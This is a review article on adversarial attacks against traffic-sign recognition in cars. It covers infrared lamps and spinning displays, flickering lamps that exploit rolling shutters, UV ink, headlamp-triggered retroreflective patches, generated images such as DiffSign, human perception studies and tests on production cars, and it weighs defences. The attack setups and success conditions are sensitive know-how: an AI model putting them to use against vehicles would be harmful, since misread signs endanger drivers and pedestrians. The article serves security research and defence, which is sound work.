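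Tan and colleagues tested this attack on 1,000 pictures of everyday objects and eight classifiers. They averaged over a small range around each size setting so that the attack wouldn't depend on an exact size. They used three random target classes, one each for pictures at about 0.5, 1 and 1.5 times their original size. The classifier ResNet-50 gave the intended class in 87%, 99% and almost 100% of cases, respectively.

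In a supplementary test, the team simulated views from the front, above and below. The front view left the picture unchanged. For the other two, they shrank the top or bottom edge to half its width and moved it a quarter of the way into the picture. Averaged over the eight classifiers and three views, the targeted success rate was about 94%. Five classifiers had rates of 99% or more, and the lowest rate was 77%.

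The distortion was severe enough to cause classification errors without any attack. ResNet-50 recognised 93.2% of the clean pictures from the front but only 72.1% and 75.4% in the other two views, so these views involve much more than a small change of position. The distortion alone doesn't explain the attack's success, because ordinary errors would rarely produce one chosen class out of 1,000.

### From simulated views to a car's camera

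The simulated views would be extreme for a road sign. One edge appears half as long as the opposite edge, so it would have to be twice as far from the camera. The edges of a 60 cm sign can differ in distance by at most 60 cm, so a camera pointed at the sign would have to be within about 90 cm of its centre.

The driver and the windscreen camera see a sign from almost the same perspective. If two identical cameras, one at the driver's eye and one behind the windscreen, were the same distance from a flat sign and had their sensors parallel to its face, their pictures of the sign would differ only in its position in the image. If the sign were turned by 10 degrees on its post, a sideways offset of 40 cm between the cameras would change the width of a sign 100 pixels wide by less than one pixel at 10 metres. Between two video frames, a car at 50 km/h moves close enough to make the same sign about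 5 pixels wider.

A pattern whose reading changed with such a small difference would be unstable from one frame to the next. Averaging over nearby views, which Tan and colleagues use to make their patterns reliable, wouldn't solve this. The ranges in their scaling test, around 0.5, 1 and 1.5, were well apart, but a range wide enough to cover a moving, vibrating car would contain both the driver's view and the camera's, and the program can't optimize for two different answers to the same picture.

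The attacker has little need for such a switch, because a flat print can mislead the camera without one. A switch would be more useful against an inspector who photographs the sign from another position and runs the picture through a classifier.

A change of distance is a more realistic trigger for a misreading than a change of angle. A sign is three times as large in the image at 10 metres as at 30, the same ratio as between the largest and smallest pictures in the scaling test. A car's software may remove much of this difference by resizing every sign to a fixed size, but the distant sign would still be blurrier, and Tan and colleagues also made patterns that respond to blur. Such a sign could be read correctly at 30 metres and wrongly at 10. A system that compares frames might detect it from the change of class.

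Printing is another obstacle. The classifier tests all used digital pictures and limited each change to 8 of 255 brightness levels, or about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changes in the DARTS prints often reached several times that. A limited search found no physical test of a flat road sign whose pattern misleads a classifier from one angle but not from another.

A screen could change its pattern as the viewer moves. Bagley and colleagues mention an earlier patch that did this so the attack would keep working from different angles. But an ordinary screen shows the same picture in every direction at any moment, so the driver would see each change too.

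## What can the camera record that the driver cannot see?

A car's camera can record some things the driver can't see, even from the same position. Many camera sensors respond to infrared light, and their short exposures can catch flicker that the eye sees as steady light. An attacker can use either difference to mark a sign with a pattern that only the camera records. Other attacks use ink or reflective patches that stay inconspicuous until a particular light reaches them, but the driver may then see the pattern too.

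### Light beyond the red end of vision

People cannot see light with a wavelength above about 760 nanometres, at the far end of red. The silicon in a camera sensor responds up to about 1,000 nanometres, and light between these two wavelengths is called near-infrared. The camera has no separate colour for it. It shows up as red, purple or magenta, depending on the sensor (Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues, *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, 2026).

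A filter in front of the sensor can block near-infrared light. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, 2025) argues that many carmakers leave it out because it adds cost and makes the camera less useful in the dark. The number of vulnerable cars depends on whether this is true, and neither team tested the claim on a production car. Both teams mainly used a small camera module without a filter. Zimmer and colleagues also tried a camera model from the reference design for Apollo, Baidu's automated driving system, and nine of their ten patterns worked on it.

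Recent work on infrared attacks against signs began with *Invisible Reflections*, which Takami Sato and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2024. They shone an infrared laser onto part of a sign, and the reflection appeared in the camera's picture as a purple or magenta area. Zimmer and colleagues point out that this method offers few possible shapes, so an attacker can cause an error but can't choose which wrong sign is read. The attacker also has to bring large equipment to within 25 metres of the sign, according to *Trapped by Their Own Light* (Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues, 2025).

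### Infrared shadows that imitate another sign

Zimmer and colleagues replaced the laser with an infrared lamp that shines through a transparent film. Small dark squares on the film cast shadows on the sign. In the camera's picture, most of the sign has a pinkish tint, but the shadowed areas keep their normal colour. The driver sees neither the tint nor the shadows. Since the squares can go almost anywhere, the attacker has far more patterns to choose from than with a laser spot.

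The team computed the patterns on ordinary photographs, so they needed a way to predict the tint. For each colour channel $c$ (red, green or blue), they used

$$\text{IR}_c = \text{VIS}_c + \rho_c\,\text{VIS}_{\text{red}}$$

Here $\text{VIS}_c$ is the channel's value in normal light, and the factor $\rho_c$ sets how much the lamp adds. Suppose a white area has a value of 100 in all three channels, and the factors are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.5. The lamp changes the area to 190, 130 and 150, which is pink. A black digit with values of 10 becomes 19, 13 and 15, which is still black. These numbers are invented, but the team estimated the real factors from pairs of photographs with the lamp on and off. The factors get smaller as the surroundings get brighter, because the lamp's output stays the same.

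A program then searches for a pattern by trial and error, in what is called a black-box attack. It moves some of the squares to random places, checks the classifier's confidences, and keeps the move only if confidence in the target sign rises relative to the most likely alternative. To account for conditions on real roads, the program also averages over simulated angles, distances and small misalignments.

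Ambient light limits the attack. The table shows success rates on digital pictures for making a classifier read any higher speed limit as 20 and for making it read a stop sign as a speed limit. Lux measures how much light falls on a surface.

| Light on the sign | Higher limit read as 20 | Stop sign read as a speed limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 lux | 96% | 76% |
| 2,000 lux | 92% | 69% |
| 3,000 lux | 81% | 57% |
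| 4,000 lux | 41% | 15% |

With real signs, the lamp and film produced a clear pattern only in ambient light of up to about 1,100 lux. Direct sunlight on a sign usually exceeds 100,000 lux, so the attack is suited to dusk, night, deep shade and covered car parks, but not to a sunny road.

The attack worked well within that limit. The team tested ten patterns for each goal at about 1,000 lux, mostly with the camera 4 metres in front of the sign and 2 metres to the side. For each goal, all ten patterns worked indoors and at least eight worked outdoors. When a car approached from 30 metres at 10 or 30 km/h, the attacks succeeded in 80% to 99% of frames. At 30 km/h, the software read a stop sign as a speed limit in 84.5% of frames. These rates are for images already cropped to the sign, so the car's software didn't have to find the sign first, except in a separate hiding attack.

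The patterns worked less reliably on classifiers other than the one they were computed on. They caused a second classifier to misclassify the sign in 56% to 77% of digital tests, but the team did not report how often the result was the sign the attacker intended.

### A spinning display

Kühr and colleagues put the infrared light source on the sign itself, using a persistence-of-vision display, a spinning blade with a row of small lamps. When the lamps give off visible light, the eye merges the moving light into a complete picture. With infrared lamps, the driver sees no picture, but the camera can record one.

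The camera has to keep its shutter open for at least one full turn of the blade. If $t_{\text{exp}}$ is the exposure time and $f_{\text{rot}}$ is the number of turns per second, the condition is

$$t_{\text{exp}} \ge \frac{1}{f_{\text{rot}}}$$

With an exposure of 1/30 second, the blade needs to turn only 30 times a second. In bright daylight, a camera may use an exposure of 1/1,000 second, so the blade would have to turn 1,000 times a second. The attack therefore works only in dim light, when exposures are long.

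The researchers filmed a stop sign and a German 30 km/h sign from 5, 10, 15 and 20 metres, with a display up to 30 cm wide in front of them. They ran the videos through 12 models and measured the share of frames each one misread. The first two classifiers misread the 30 sign in 2% to 17% of frames at 5 metres, but in 77% to 99.5% at 10 metres. When the display showed a full circle on the stop sign, eight of the other ten models misread every frame at 20 metres, though one of the eight also made errors at that distance with the lamps off. At 5 metres, none of the ten misread more than 9% of frames. A car that updates its reading as it approaches could therefore still read the sign correctly, but very late.

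The classifier's most common wrong label was "no vehicles". In Germany that sign is an empty white disc with a red rim, roughly what remains of a speed-limit sign when a bright light washes out the number. The attacker can switch the attack on and off and change its shape, but the experiments don't show that the attacker can choose which label the classifier gives.

Two control tests support the claim that the light causes the errors. With the blade spinning but the lamps off, the first two classifiers read almost every frame correctly. When the team moved the lit display to the edge of the stop sign, these classifiers misread at most about 5% of frames from 5 or 10 metres. When the team tested the attack on five slow drives through an indoor car park, the seven classifiers misread between 23% and 98% of frames.

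A driver can't see the infrared light but might notice the machine. Kühr and colleagues describe its spinning blade as nearly transparent, and their portable version is 15 cm wide. But the machine has a motor at its centre and sits on the front of the sign, so anyone who looks closely could see it.

### What an infrared filter would cost

An infrared filter blocks these patterns before they reach the software. Kühr and colleagues tested the same sensor with and without one. Two classifiers misread every picture of the attacked sign taken without the filter. Adding the filter removed the display from the pictures, and both classifiers then read every one correctly, with an average confidence of about 93%.

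Zimmer and colleagues agree that a filter on the camera would hide their pattern, but they consider this impractical. Cars use near-infrared light to detect lane markings and their surroundings at night, and refitting cameras already on the road would be expensive. They also tried putting an infrared-absorbing film on the sign, but this made the sign harder to recognise in normal light.

Their objection is stronger for a camera used for every task than for one used only to read signs. Road signs reflect visible light from headlamps, so a camera doesn't need infrared to read them at night. A car with several cameras could have a filter on one and use that one for signs, although this would add cost and nobody in these studies tested it.

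Both teams also built software detectors. Kühr and colleagues' program flags very bright areas whose surroundings contain more high red and blue values than high green ones, because infrared light leaves that trace on their sensor. It raised two false alarms on about 27,000 normal pictures and detected between 55% and 99% of the attacks, depending on the sign, the lighting and the size of the display. Other sensors may record infrared in a different colour, so the rule would need adjusting for each camera model.

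Shadow squares break a sign into many pieces, so Zimmer and colleagues' program divides the picture into shapes and rejects it if there are too many. When the camera stood still, about 2% of attacks got through. From a moving car, 25% did, and the program also rejected about 3% of genuine signs. Distant signs are small and hard to divide, so the researchers had to lower the limit from 22 shapes to 9. They chose both limits using the same pictures they reported results on, so the detector may do worse on new roads.

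### Stripes from a flickering lamp

A camera can also record the flicker of a visible lamp that changes too fast for people to notice, and an infrared filter doesn't prevent this. Most car cameras have a rolling shutter, which exposes the rows of the picture one after another. If the lamp changes between rows, some rows come out brighter or a different colour. The camera then records coloured stripes on a sign that looks steadily lit to the driver, because people can't follow flicker above about 50 to 90 changes a second.

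*Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* presents an attack based on this effect, called GhostStripe. Let $f(t)$ be the lamp's brightness at time $t$, from 0 to 1, and let $t_{\text{ro}}$ be the delay between one row and the next. The lamp's contribution to row $v$ is its average brightness while that row is collecting light:

$$g(v)=\frac{1}{t_{\text{exp}}}\int_{v\,t_{\text{ro}}}^{v\,t_{\text{ro}}+t_{\text{exp}}} f(t)\,dt$$

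On the test camera, each row starts recording 30 microseconds after the one above it. With an exposure of 1/1,000 second (1,000 microseconds), a sudden change in the lamp spreads over about $1{,}000/30 \approx 33$ rows. At 20 metres, a sign 75 cm tall covers about 150 rows of the picture, so several distinct stripes can fit on it. With an exposure of 1/250 second, the same change spreads over about 133 rows and the stripes blur together.

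The measurements fit this calculation. In a scale model of a road, GhostStripe worked at all tested distances with exposures of 1/750 second or less. At 1/500 second it was reliable only when the sign was closer than the equivalent of 17.5 metres, and at 1/250 second it never produced the chosen wrong sign. GhostStripe needs short exposures and the spinning display needs long ones, so a camera setting that allows one attack tends to prevent the other.

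The stripes also have to stay in place on the sign. If the flicker doesn't match the camera's frame rate, they roll up or down, and the classifier's answer keeps changing. As the car approaches, the sign grows and moves within the picture, so the attacker has to track the car and keep adjusting the flicker. The simpler version of GhostStripe does this but can't control where on the sign the stripes settle, so the attacker can't choose which wrong answer the classifier gives. The targeted version detects when each frame begins, using a sensor that someone has attached to the camera's power cable.

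The researchers drove a car at about 10 km/h towards a real stop sign on partly cloudy days, with the camera behind the windscreen. In the simpler version's best run, the classifier gave the same wrong answer in 94% of frames, which is the widely quoted figure. On average, the classifier misread 81.5% of frames with this version, but it gave the same wrong answer in only about half of all frames. The targeted version made the classifier report the chosen sign in 83% of frames on average and 97% in its best run. The targeted results did not clearly change at 20 and 30 km/h.

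These averages come from white-box attacks. In black-box tests, the simpler version caused errors in an average of 73% of frames, and the targeted version in 82%. Other signs could be harder to attack. In a stationary test, the simpler black-box version never made the classifier misread a yield sign, perhaps because of the sign's triangular shape.

GhostStripe works in ordinary daylight, unlike the infrared attacks, but direct sunlight can overwhelm the lamp's light. It can attack only one car at a time and needs the details of that car's camera. The driver cannot see the flicker but can see that a lamp is lighting the sign. The researchers did not ask people whether the lit sign looked suspicious.

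The GhostStripe paper discusses several defences but tests none of them. A global shutter exposes all rows at once, so the flicker would change the brightness or colour of the whole sign instead of drawing stripes on it. A camera could also expose its rows in random order, which would scatter the pattern. Both require different hardware. Longer exposures would weaken the stripes but also blur moving scenes. A later defence called GhostBuster targets GhostStripe.

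### Ink that glows under ultraviolet light

Fluorescent ink absorbs ultraviolet light, which people can't see, and gives off visible light. An attacker can put a nearly invisible pattern on a sign and make it glow later by shining an ultraviolet lamp on it. One such attack, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, had a reported success rate of 98.31% in low light. Brighter surroundings make the glow less visible to both cameras and people.

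Only the trigger is invisible in this attack. The glow is visible light, so a driver who arrives while the lamp is on can see the same pattern as the camera. The ink hides the attack from people who pass when the lamp is off, such as a road inspector in the daytime. When the lamp is on, the attack works like the graffiti-style stickers on the stop sign.

A camera filter that blocks ultraviolet or infrared leaves the glow in the picture, because the ultraviolet light changes into visible light at the sign, before it reaches the camera.

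### Patches that the headlamps switch on

Tsuruoka and colleagues use the car's headlamps to trigger the attack. Their patches are made of retroreflective sheeting, which uses glass beads or tiny prisms to return light toward its source. A white patch on a white part of a sign is hard to notice by day. At night, it can reflect the headlamps much more strongly than the surface around it, and the camera records a bright block. The attacker doesn't need a lamp or a power supply and can leave after attaching the patch.

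The team's program chooses the patch's size and position by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\big[p(X_{\text{night}})-\alpha\,p(X_{\text{day}})\big]$$

where $p$ is the model's confidence in the correct sign, $X_{\text{night}}$ and $X_{\text{day}}$ are simulated pictures of the patched sign, and $\alpha$ weights the daytime result. The average covers different lighting and camera angles. A good patch makes the model lose the correct sign at night and recognise it by day. The daytime term measures only whether the software still works, so the team had to check separately whether people would notice the patch.

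In the driving tests, a car approached an American stop sign and a 65 mph sign at 5, 15 and 25 km/h. The attack counted as a success if the software misread the sign or failed to find it. For the 65 mph sign, it succeeded in at least 96% of frames at every distance from 15 to 50 metres. For the stop sign, the paper reports success above 93% beyond 35 metres at all speeds, but its results include 87% and 89% for one model at 25 km/h. Between 15 and 20 metres, the stop-sign rates ranged from 28% to 78%. The attack was less successful in tests on two production cars.

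The stop-sign patch needed fairly dark surroundings. It worked in 41.5% of pictures at 1,170 lux, 86% at 900 lux and all of them at 530 lux, about ten minutes before sunset. The patch on the 65 mph sign still worked more than 90% of the time at up to 4,000 lux.

### What the driver sees at night

Retroreflective material returns most of the light close to the lamp it came from, so the reflection looks brighter the closer the viewer is to that lamp. In the study, the headlamps are 0.75 m above the road. With the heights used earlier for an ordinary car, the driver's eyes are 0.35 m above the lamps and the windscreen camera is 0.55 m above them. Seen from a sign 15 m away, the vertical angle is about 1.3 degrees between lamp and eye, and about 2.1 degrees between lamp and camera. The driver also usually sits closer to one of the lamps than the camera does. A reflection bright enough to mislead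 the camera should therefore be at least as bright for the driver.

Some of the team's results show how much the angle between headlamp and camera can matter. In one stationary test at 15 metres, a stop-sign patch always fooled a classifier when the camera was level with the headlamps. When the team raised the camera by 25 cm, the success rate fell to 45%, and at 50 cm it fell to zero. Patches made for a detector or a speed-limit sign kept working. In the driving tests, the camera was behind the windscreen, and the stop-sign patch worked better from far away, where the angle is smaller.

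In a user study, Tsuruoka and colleagues asked 50 people recruited online to rate how natural the signs in 60 pictures looked, from 1 (very natural) to 5 (very unnatural). The 37 who passed an attention check gave unaltered signs an average of 1.81 across all scenes, the two types of patch 1.94 and 2.04, and two older sticker attacks 3.69 and 4.19. The team concludes that the patches look almost as natural as ordinary signs.

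But those averages include daytime pictures and views from the pavement, where the headlamps don't shine back at the observer. The scores for the driver's view at night are less favourable:

| Distance | Unaltered stop sign | Patch made for a detector | Patch made for a classifier | Older sticker attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 1.82 | 1.91 | 1.94 | 3.68 |
| 15 m | 1.82 | 1.82 | 2.18 | 3.65 |
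| 20 m | 1.76 | 2.21 | 2.82 | 1.94 |

At 20 metres, the patch made for a classifier scored a full point worse than the unaltered sign. The older stickers looked more natural than either patch because they almost disappeared in the dark, while the patches still shone. The study included no pictures from beyond 35 metres, where the stop-sign attack was most reliable and the angle between the lamps and the driver's eyes is even smaller. A computer screen also can't reproduce the glare of a bright reflection on a dark road.

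The driver and the camera may both see the patch as a bright block. The driver can ignore it and still read "stop", but the software may not ignore it. The patch is hidden mainly from pedestrians and from anyone who inspects the sign by day.

### Polarising the headlamps

Tsuruoka and colleagues tested a defence that puts a polarising filter on the headlamps and another, turned by 90 degrees, on the camera. The first filter lets through only light that vibrates in one direction. According to the team, a retroreflective patch reflects this light without changing its direction of vibration, so the camera's filter blocks it. An ordinary rough surface scrambles the direction, so some of the light it reflects reaches the camera.

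In tests at 15 metres, the filters stopped every attack on the stop sign. They also stopped every attack on the 65 mph sign when the target was a detector, but a classifier still misread that sign in 25% of cases. With the filters in place, the software recognised all unaltered signs.

Road signs are themselves retroreflective, so the filters should darken their reflection as well. A polarising filter on the headlamps also absorbs about half of their light. The team tested recognition with the filters only at 15 metres, so its success there doesn't show whether the camera could still read an ordinary sign at 50 metres.

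## Do people notice that anything is wrong?

Researchers often call a misleading sign "stealthy", but they can mean three different things by it:

- **People can't see the change.** The infrared patterns meet this standard, unless someone spots the lamp or the spinning blade.
- **People see the change but find it ordinary.** Eykholt's stickers pass for graffiti, and the study of retroreflective patches asked people how natural the signs looked.
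- **People don't take the object for the sign that the software reports.** A garish disc from DARTS can meet this standard even if every driver stares at it.

A sign can meet one standard and fail another. For example, a perfect copy of a stop sign looks ordinary, but everyone reads it as a stop sign. The usual definition of an adversarial example doesn't settle which standard to use. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) points out that an attacker only has to design an adversarial example to cause a mistake, and that it need not be invisible.

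### Why a pixel limit is a poor measure

Many attacks limit how much each colour value can change on a scale from 0 to 255. If the limit is low enough, people can't see the change. In the best-known example, a classifier labels a picture of a panda "gibbon" after a change that Elsayed and colleagues note is too small for a standard 8-bit image file to store.

Changes that work on a road are larger. Morgulis and colleagues had already noted that the size of a change is a poor guide to whether people notice it. Size is also a poor guide to how people then read the sign. A few dark pixels can close the gaps in a 3, and every driver would then read it as an 8. A shadow across the whole sign alters far more pixels, but drivers ignore it.

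*The Outline of Deception*, which tests changes around the edge of a sign, shows that measures of how much a picture has changed can be misleading about what people notice. One measure, structural similarity, equals 1 for two identical pictures. A conspicuous square patch scored 0.959, the study's own edge patch 0.929 and an imitation shadow 0.818. The square patch scored highest because it changed only about 3.5% of the picture. The imitation shadow also changed the average pixel three times as much as the edge patch did, though shadows fall on real signs every day.

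The study also tries to keep the patch's colour close to that of its surroundings. It measures the difference as

$$\Delta E=\sqrt{(\Delta L)^2+(\Delta a)^2+(\Delta b)^2}$$

where $L$ is lightness, $a$ runs from green to red and $b$ from blue to yellow. The program penalises only differences above 12. On the scale that the study itself cites, anything from 10 to 49 is clearly noticeable.

The formula also compares average colours. A ring of black and white blocks can have the same average as plain grey, so it could score close to zero against a grey border. Other terms in the program discourage mismatched textures, but they too compare numbers computed from the pictures, not people's reactions.

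An object that an attacker creates from scratch may have no original picture to compare it with. The only way to learn what people take it for is to ask them.

### Do drivers overlook the edge?

*The Outline of Deception* assumes that drivers overlook a sign's border but presents no eye-tracking data to support this, and it leaves human testing to future work.

The patch is large enough for drivers to see. Its width is 4% of the picture's shorter side, or about 2.4 cm if a 60 cm sign fills the picture. That is more than three times the smallest detail a driver can make out from 25 metres. At that distance, the whole sign also fits within the area that the eye sees sharply. Its border starts to fall outside that area only at about 17 metres, when the driver should have finished reading.

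If drivers miss the patch, it must be because they ignore the border. That is plausible, since the border doesn't help them read the number, but it is still a guess.

The physical tests were also modest. The team printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone from 0.5 to 1.5 metres away. If a print filled the width of the page, photographing it from 1.5 metres was equivalent to viewing a 60 cm sign from about 4.3 metres. The classifier the team had made the patches for misread 78.3% of the pictures, and three other classifiers misread 43% to 52%. The patches worked less often as the distance grew.

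### How DiffSign makes its objects

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* tests its objects on people as well as software. Its method, DiffSign, uses Stable Diffusion 2.1, a model that turns a written description into an image by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. Because an ordinary description of a stop sign would produce a stop sign, the attacker asks for one that lacks a feature people rely on, such as a sign with a painted ghost in place of the word "STOP".

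The program puts each generated picture into a street scene and runs the detector YOLO v5 on it. It then adjusts the starting noise and one other numerical input to the image model, leaving the model itself unchanged, to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_s+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_d,\qquad \mathcal{L}_d=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(0,\,s-c_i)^2$$

The detection loss $\mathcal{L}_d$ covers the $n$ candidate boxes that overlap the object most. In each box, $c_i$ is the detector's confidence in the target sign, and $s$ is the minimum confidence required to report that sign.

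The similarity loss $\mathcal{L}_s$ comes from CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a text. The program gives CLIP only the replaced part of the description, such as the ghost, so drawing the word "STOP" does not improve the similarity score. When the team removed this loss, the stop-sign attack still succeeded in 88.6% of simulated cases, but the pictures often contained the word, so people could read them as stop signs. The success rate does not reflect this problem.

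Stable Diffusion contains little information about Chinese speed-limit signs, and the simulated attack on them initially succeeded in only 14.6% of cases. Editing part of a picture of a real sign raised the success rate to 82.5%.

The team then printed 60 cm posters and filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away. Across different angles and light conditions, the detector reported the intended sign in 83.3% of frames. The rate for the speed-limit poster was at least 96.6% in sun, under cloud and at night, while the rate for the stop-sign poster was 85.4% in sun and 47.8% at night.

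### What 121 people saw

DiffSign requires that people not mistake the object for the target sign, and also that the object look realistic and inconspicuous in everyday surroundings. Its developers asked 121 people whether each picture contained a real sign of the target type and whether it was likely to appear in daily life.

| Picture | "Contains a real sign" | "Likely in daily life" |
|---|---|---|
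| Real sign | 90% | not reported |
| NDD, without the word "STOP" | 26% | 18% |
| NDD, with the word "STOP" | 68% | 63% |
| SIB | 21% | 12% |
| Jia and colleagues' pattern | not reported | 14% |
| DiffSign | 21% | 41% |

NDD is an earlier text-to-image attack, and SIB optimises pixels directly. DiffSign did no better than SIB on the first question, so its advantage is that its pictures look more ordinary. Even so, 59% of people thought they were unlikely to appear in daily life.

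By the paper's own criteria, DiffSign fully deceived only a minority of people. Although 79% saw no real sign, only 41% found the picture ordinary, so between 20% and 41% must have given both answers.

The results show that the 68% figure refers only to NDD's pictures containing the word "STOP", although an early passage in the paper applies it to NDD's pictures in general. Without the word, the figure was 26%. The pictures also show why a single stealth score would mislead, because the most ordinary-looking attack was the one that most people took for a stop sign.

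### The word on the sign

The 42-percentage-point gap between the two NDD versions suggests that people rely heavily on the word. In a second test, DiffSign removed one feature at a time from the description of a stop sign, generated three attacks for each version and showed them to 100 people.

| Feature removed | People recognised a stop sign | Detector reported a stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 35% | 62% |
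| Colour | 28% | 69% |
| Word | 19% | 82% |
| Pattern | 37% | 71% |
| All of these | 16% | 54% |

Removing the word "STOP" hurt human recognition more than removing any other single feature, but it hurt the detector's recognition least. A person may take a red octagon with a ghost on it for street art, while the detector can still recognize it as a stop sign.

The word isn't enough for people, though, as just 35% recognised a stop sign when the team removed only the shape. Some people may have rejected the pictures because they looked generated, and the test included no picture with all its features intact to check this. Three attacks per version are also too few to rank the features with confidence.

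The word "STOP" helps software too. In simulation, NDD's average success across eight detectors rose from 15.3% to 45.8% when the pictures contained it. The finding may not apply to other signs, because speed limits depend on digits and many warning signs have no text.

### What the cars displayed

The team also tested DiffSign on two production cars from leading brands. One doesn't recognise stop signs, so the team mainly used objects meant to be read as a 5 km/h limit. On another car, they tried to produce a "Children Crossing" sign.

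The car drove past the object ten times in each set-up, on a sunny afternoon, with the object either in front of the car or to the side. Between runs, the team moved the car away and made sure it no longer had the previous sign in memory. An experimenter in the back seat watched the displays, and the intended sign appeared in 97% of runs.

That is a strong result for recognition, but the test didn't measure whether a car would brake. Its target signs also differed from those in most of the comparison with people, which were stop signs. The 97% and the 21% together therefore don't show that cars almost always react to objects that four in five people see as harmless.

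### Looking like a sign and being one

People and classifiers may label an image differently because people can distinguish what something looks like from what it is. Zhou and Firestone (2018) note in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that a cloud can look like a dog without looking as if it is a dog. A classifier with a fixed list of signs can't express that difference. A person can agree that a painted octagon looks more like a stop sign than like anything else on the list, and still know that it isn't one.

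To test how far people's judgements overlap with a machine's, Zhou and Firestone told people that a machine had labelled some strange pictures and asked them to guess the labels. When people chose between two labels for each of 48 abstract pictures, they picked the machine's label 74% of the time. In another experiment, which used altered handwritten digits that the machine had misread, 89% of participants guessed the machine's wrong answer more often than chance.

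In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) replied that counting the people who beat chance makes the agreement look much stronger than it was. In one experiment with 48 pictures and 48 labels, a person needed only two matches to be counted as agreeing. Average agreement was about 10%, against 2% by chance. For the digits, it was 16%, against 11%.

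They also tested what happens when all the possible answers are plausible. A network had labelled a fluorescent orange curve "volcano", so they offered people "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Across ten such pictures, people chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected by chance. When the alternatives were random, people chose it 49.8% of the time. This suggests that people had mostly used simple features such as colour to rule out the wrong answers.

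That strategy would help little with speed limit signs, which all have the same ring, background and style of digit. A driver who notices a strange pattern on a 30 sign probably couldn't tell whether the car will read it as 50, 60 or 80.

Another explanation for the disagreement, from Geirhos and colleagues, is that networks rely more on texture and people more on shape. In their example, people see a cat's outline filled with elephant skin as a cat, but many networks classify it as an elephant.

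The difference depends on the network. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) measured a preference for shape of 41.7% in a convolutional network and 46.9% in a newer type that compares distant parts of a picture. They also report that larger networks trained on more data now cope with some kinds of image noise better than people do, but still make different mistakes from people.

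DiffSign's results only partly fit the texture explanation. Removing the octagon reduced detection more than removing the word did, so the detector clearly used shape. But it still detected a stop sign in 54% of pictures with all the listed features removed, which suggests that it also responded to something people don't use.

### Can the same changes mislead people?

Some changes made to fool networks also influence people slightly. Elsayed and colleagues showed 38 people pictures for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flashes of noise, and asked them to choose between two answers, such as cat and dog. The researchers had altered some of the pictures to push networks towards the wrong answer. These changes, of up to 32 of the 255 brightness levels, were large enough to notice.

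In an experiment with the same design, Veerabadran and colleagues found that people's error rates were about 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the original pattern of changes than with the same pattern turned upside down. Some of this effect may have arisen because the original pattern covered important parts of the animal, since people with unlimited time to tell cats from dogs still made more errors with it (13.5%) than with the upside-down pattern (8.9%).

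To avoid that problem, the team ran three more experiments with smaller changes and no time limit, each with nearly 400 people. In one, people saw two versions of a picture and chose, for example, which of two omelettes looked more like a cat. With a change of only two brightness levels, they matched the networks' answer in 52% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A network that the team hadn't used to make the changes matched it in 85.3% of trials.

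The researchers acknowledge that the question sounds nonsensical and that people may interpret it in different ways. When the researchers simply asked what a picture showed, people made relatively few errors, even with changes of 16 levels. The effect seems real, but it gives no reason to expect drivers to read an altered 50 as an 80.

### A glance from the driver's seat

None of these studies tested people while they were driving or tracked their eye movements on a road. Participants in the DiffSign study judged still pictures, and they knew from the question which sign to look for. The paper mentions no time limit.

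A driver who only glances at the object could easily miss an odd pattern that stands out on a screen. At the edge of vision, a driver can pick up a red octagon but can't read what is on it, so more than 21% of drivers might briefly make the detector's mistake and take a DiffSign object for a stop sign. But a driver who sees the object on a T-shirt or the back of a van has a good reason to dismiss it, which people judging a picture may lack.

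Noticing the object doesn't necessarily protect the driver either. A driver who sees a strange poster of a panda has no reason to expect the car to treat it as a stop sign, and may not realize anything is wrong until the car brakes.

Researchers could test this safely in a driving simulator with an eye tracker. Drivers who don't know the purpose of the study would pass the objects in ordinary traffic and say afterwards which signs they had seen. The researchers would also need to record whether the drivers overrode the car's mistake and how long they took.

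## Do these signs fool cars on sale?

A misleading sign is dangerous only if a real car misreads it, and most of the success rates above come from research models. Carmakers' own systems are harder to fool, at least when the aim is to hide a sign. In the broadest test on production cars so far, Wang and colleagues tried 30 combinations of attack, sign and car. Twenty-eight had no effect, and the other two worked every time.

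### Thirty attempts to hide a sign

The team borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, which they call C1 to C4. By agreement with the manufacturers, they don't say which cars they tested, but the four are among five models they list: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. C1 recognises STOP signs, C3 and C4 recognise speed limits, and C2 recognises both, so the team had five recognition functions to attack.

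The researchers tried only hiding attacks, using stickers on the sign. They chose three published methods that had already transferred between research models in physical tests: a later version of the stickers by Eykholt and colleagues, the pixel-based attack SIB, and the hiding attack by Jia and colleagues. They computed each pattern on two public models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. Three methods, two models and five functions make 30 combinations.

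None of the three attacks had public code, so the team rebuilt them with advice from the original researchers. On research models, the rebuilt attacks succeeded 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of the time, compared with 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8% in the original papers. Errors in rebuilding the attacks are therefore unlikely to explain the later failures.

The tests took place on the roof of an empty parking structure on sunny afternoons. A driver started about 50 metres from the sign, too far for the car to detect it, and drove past at 5 mph (8 km/h), three times for each combination. An attack succeeded only if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. That means before the car passes a STOP sign, but as it passes a speed limit sign, because C2, C3 and C4 show a new limit only when they are halfway past. Without stickers, the cars displayed every sign correctly.

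Both successful attacks were against C2's STOP sign recognition. The Eykholt stickers computed on Faster R-CNN hid the sign in all three runs, and so did the SIB stickers computed on YOLO v5. When the team swapped the two models, neither method worked. No attack hid the 25 mph sign from any car.

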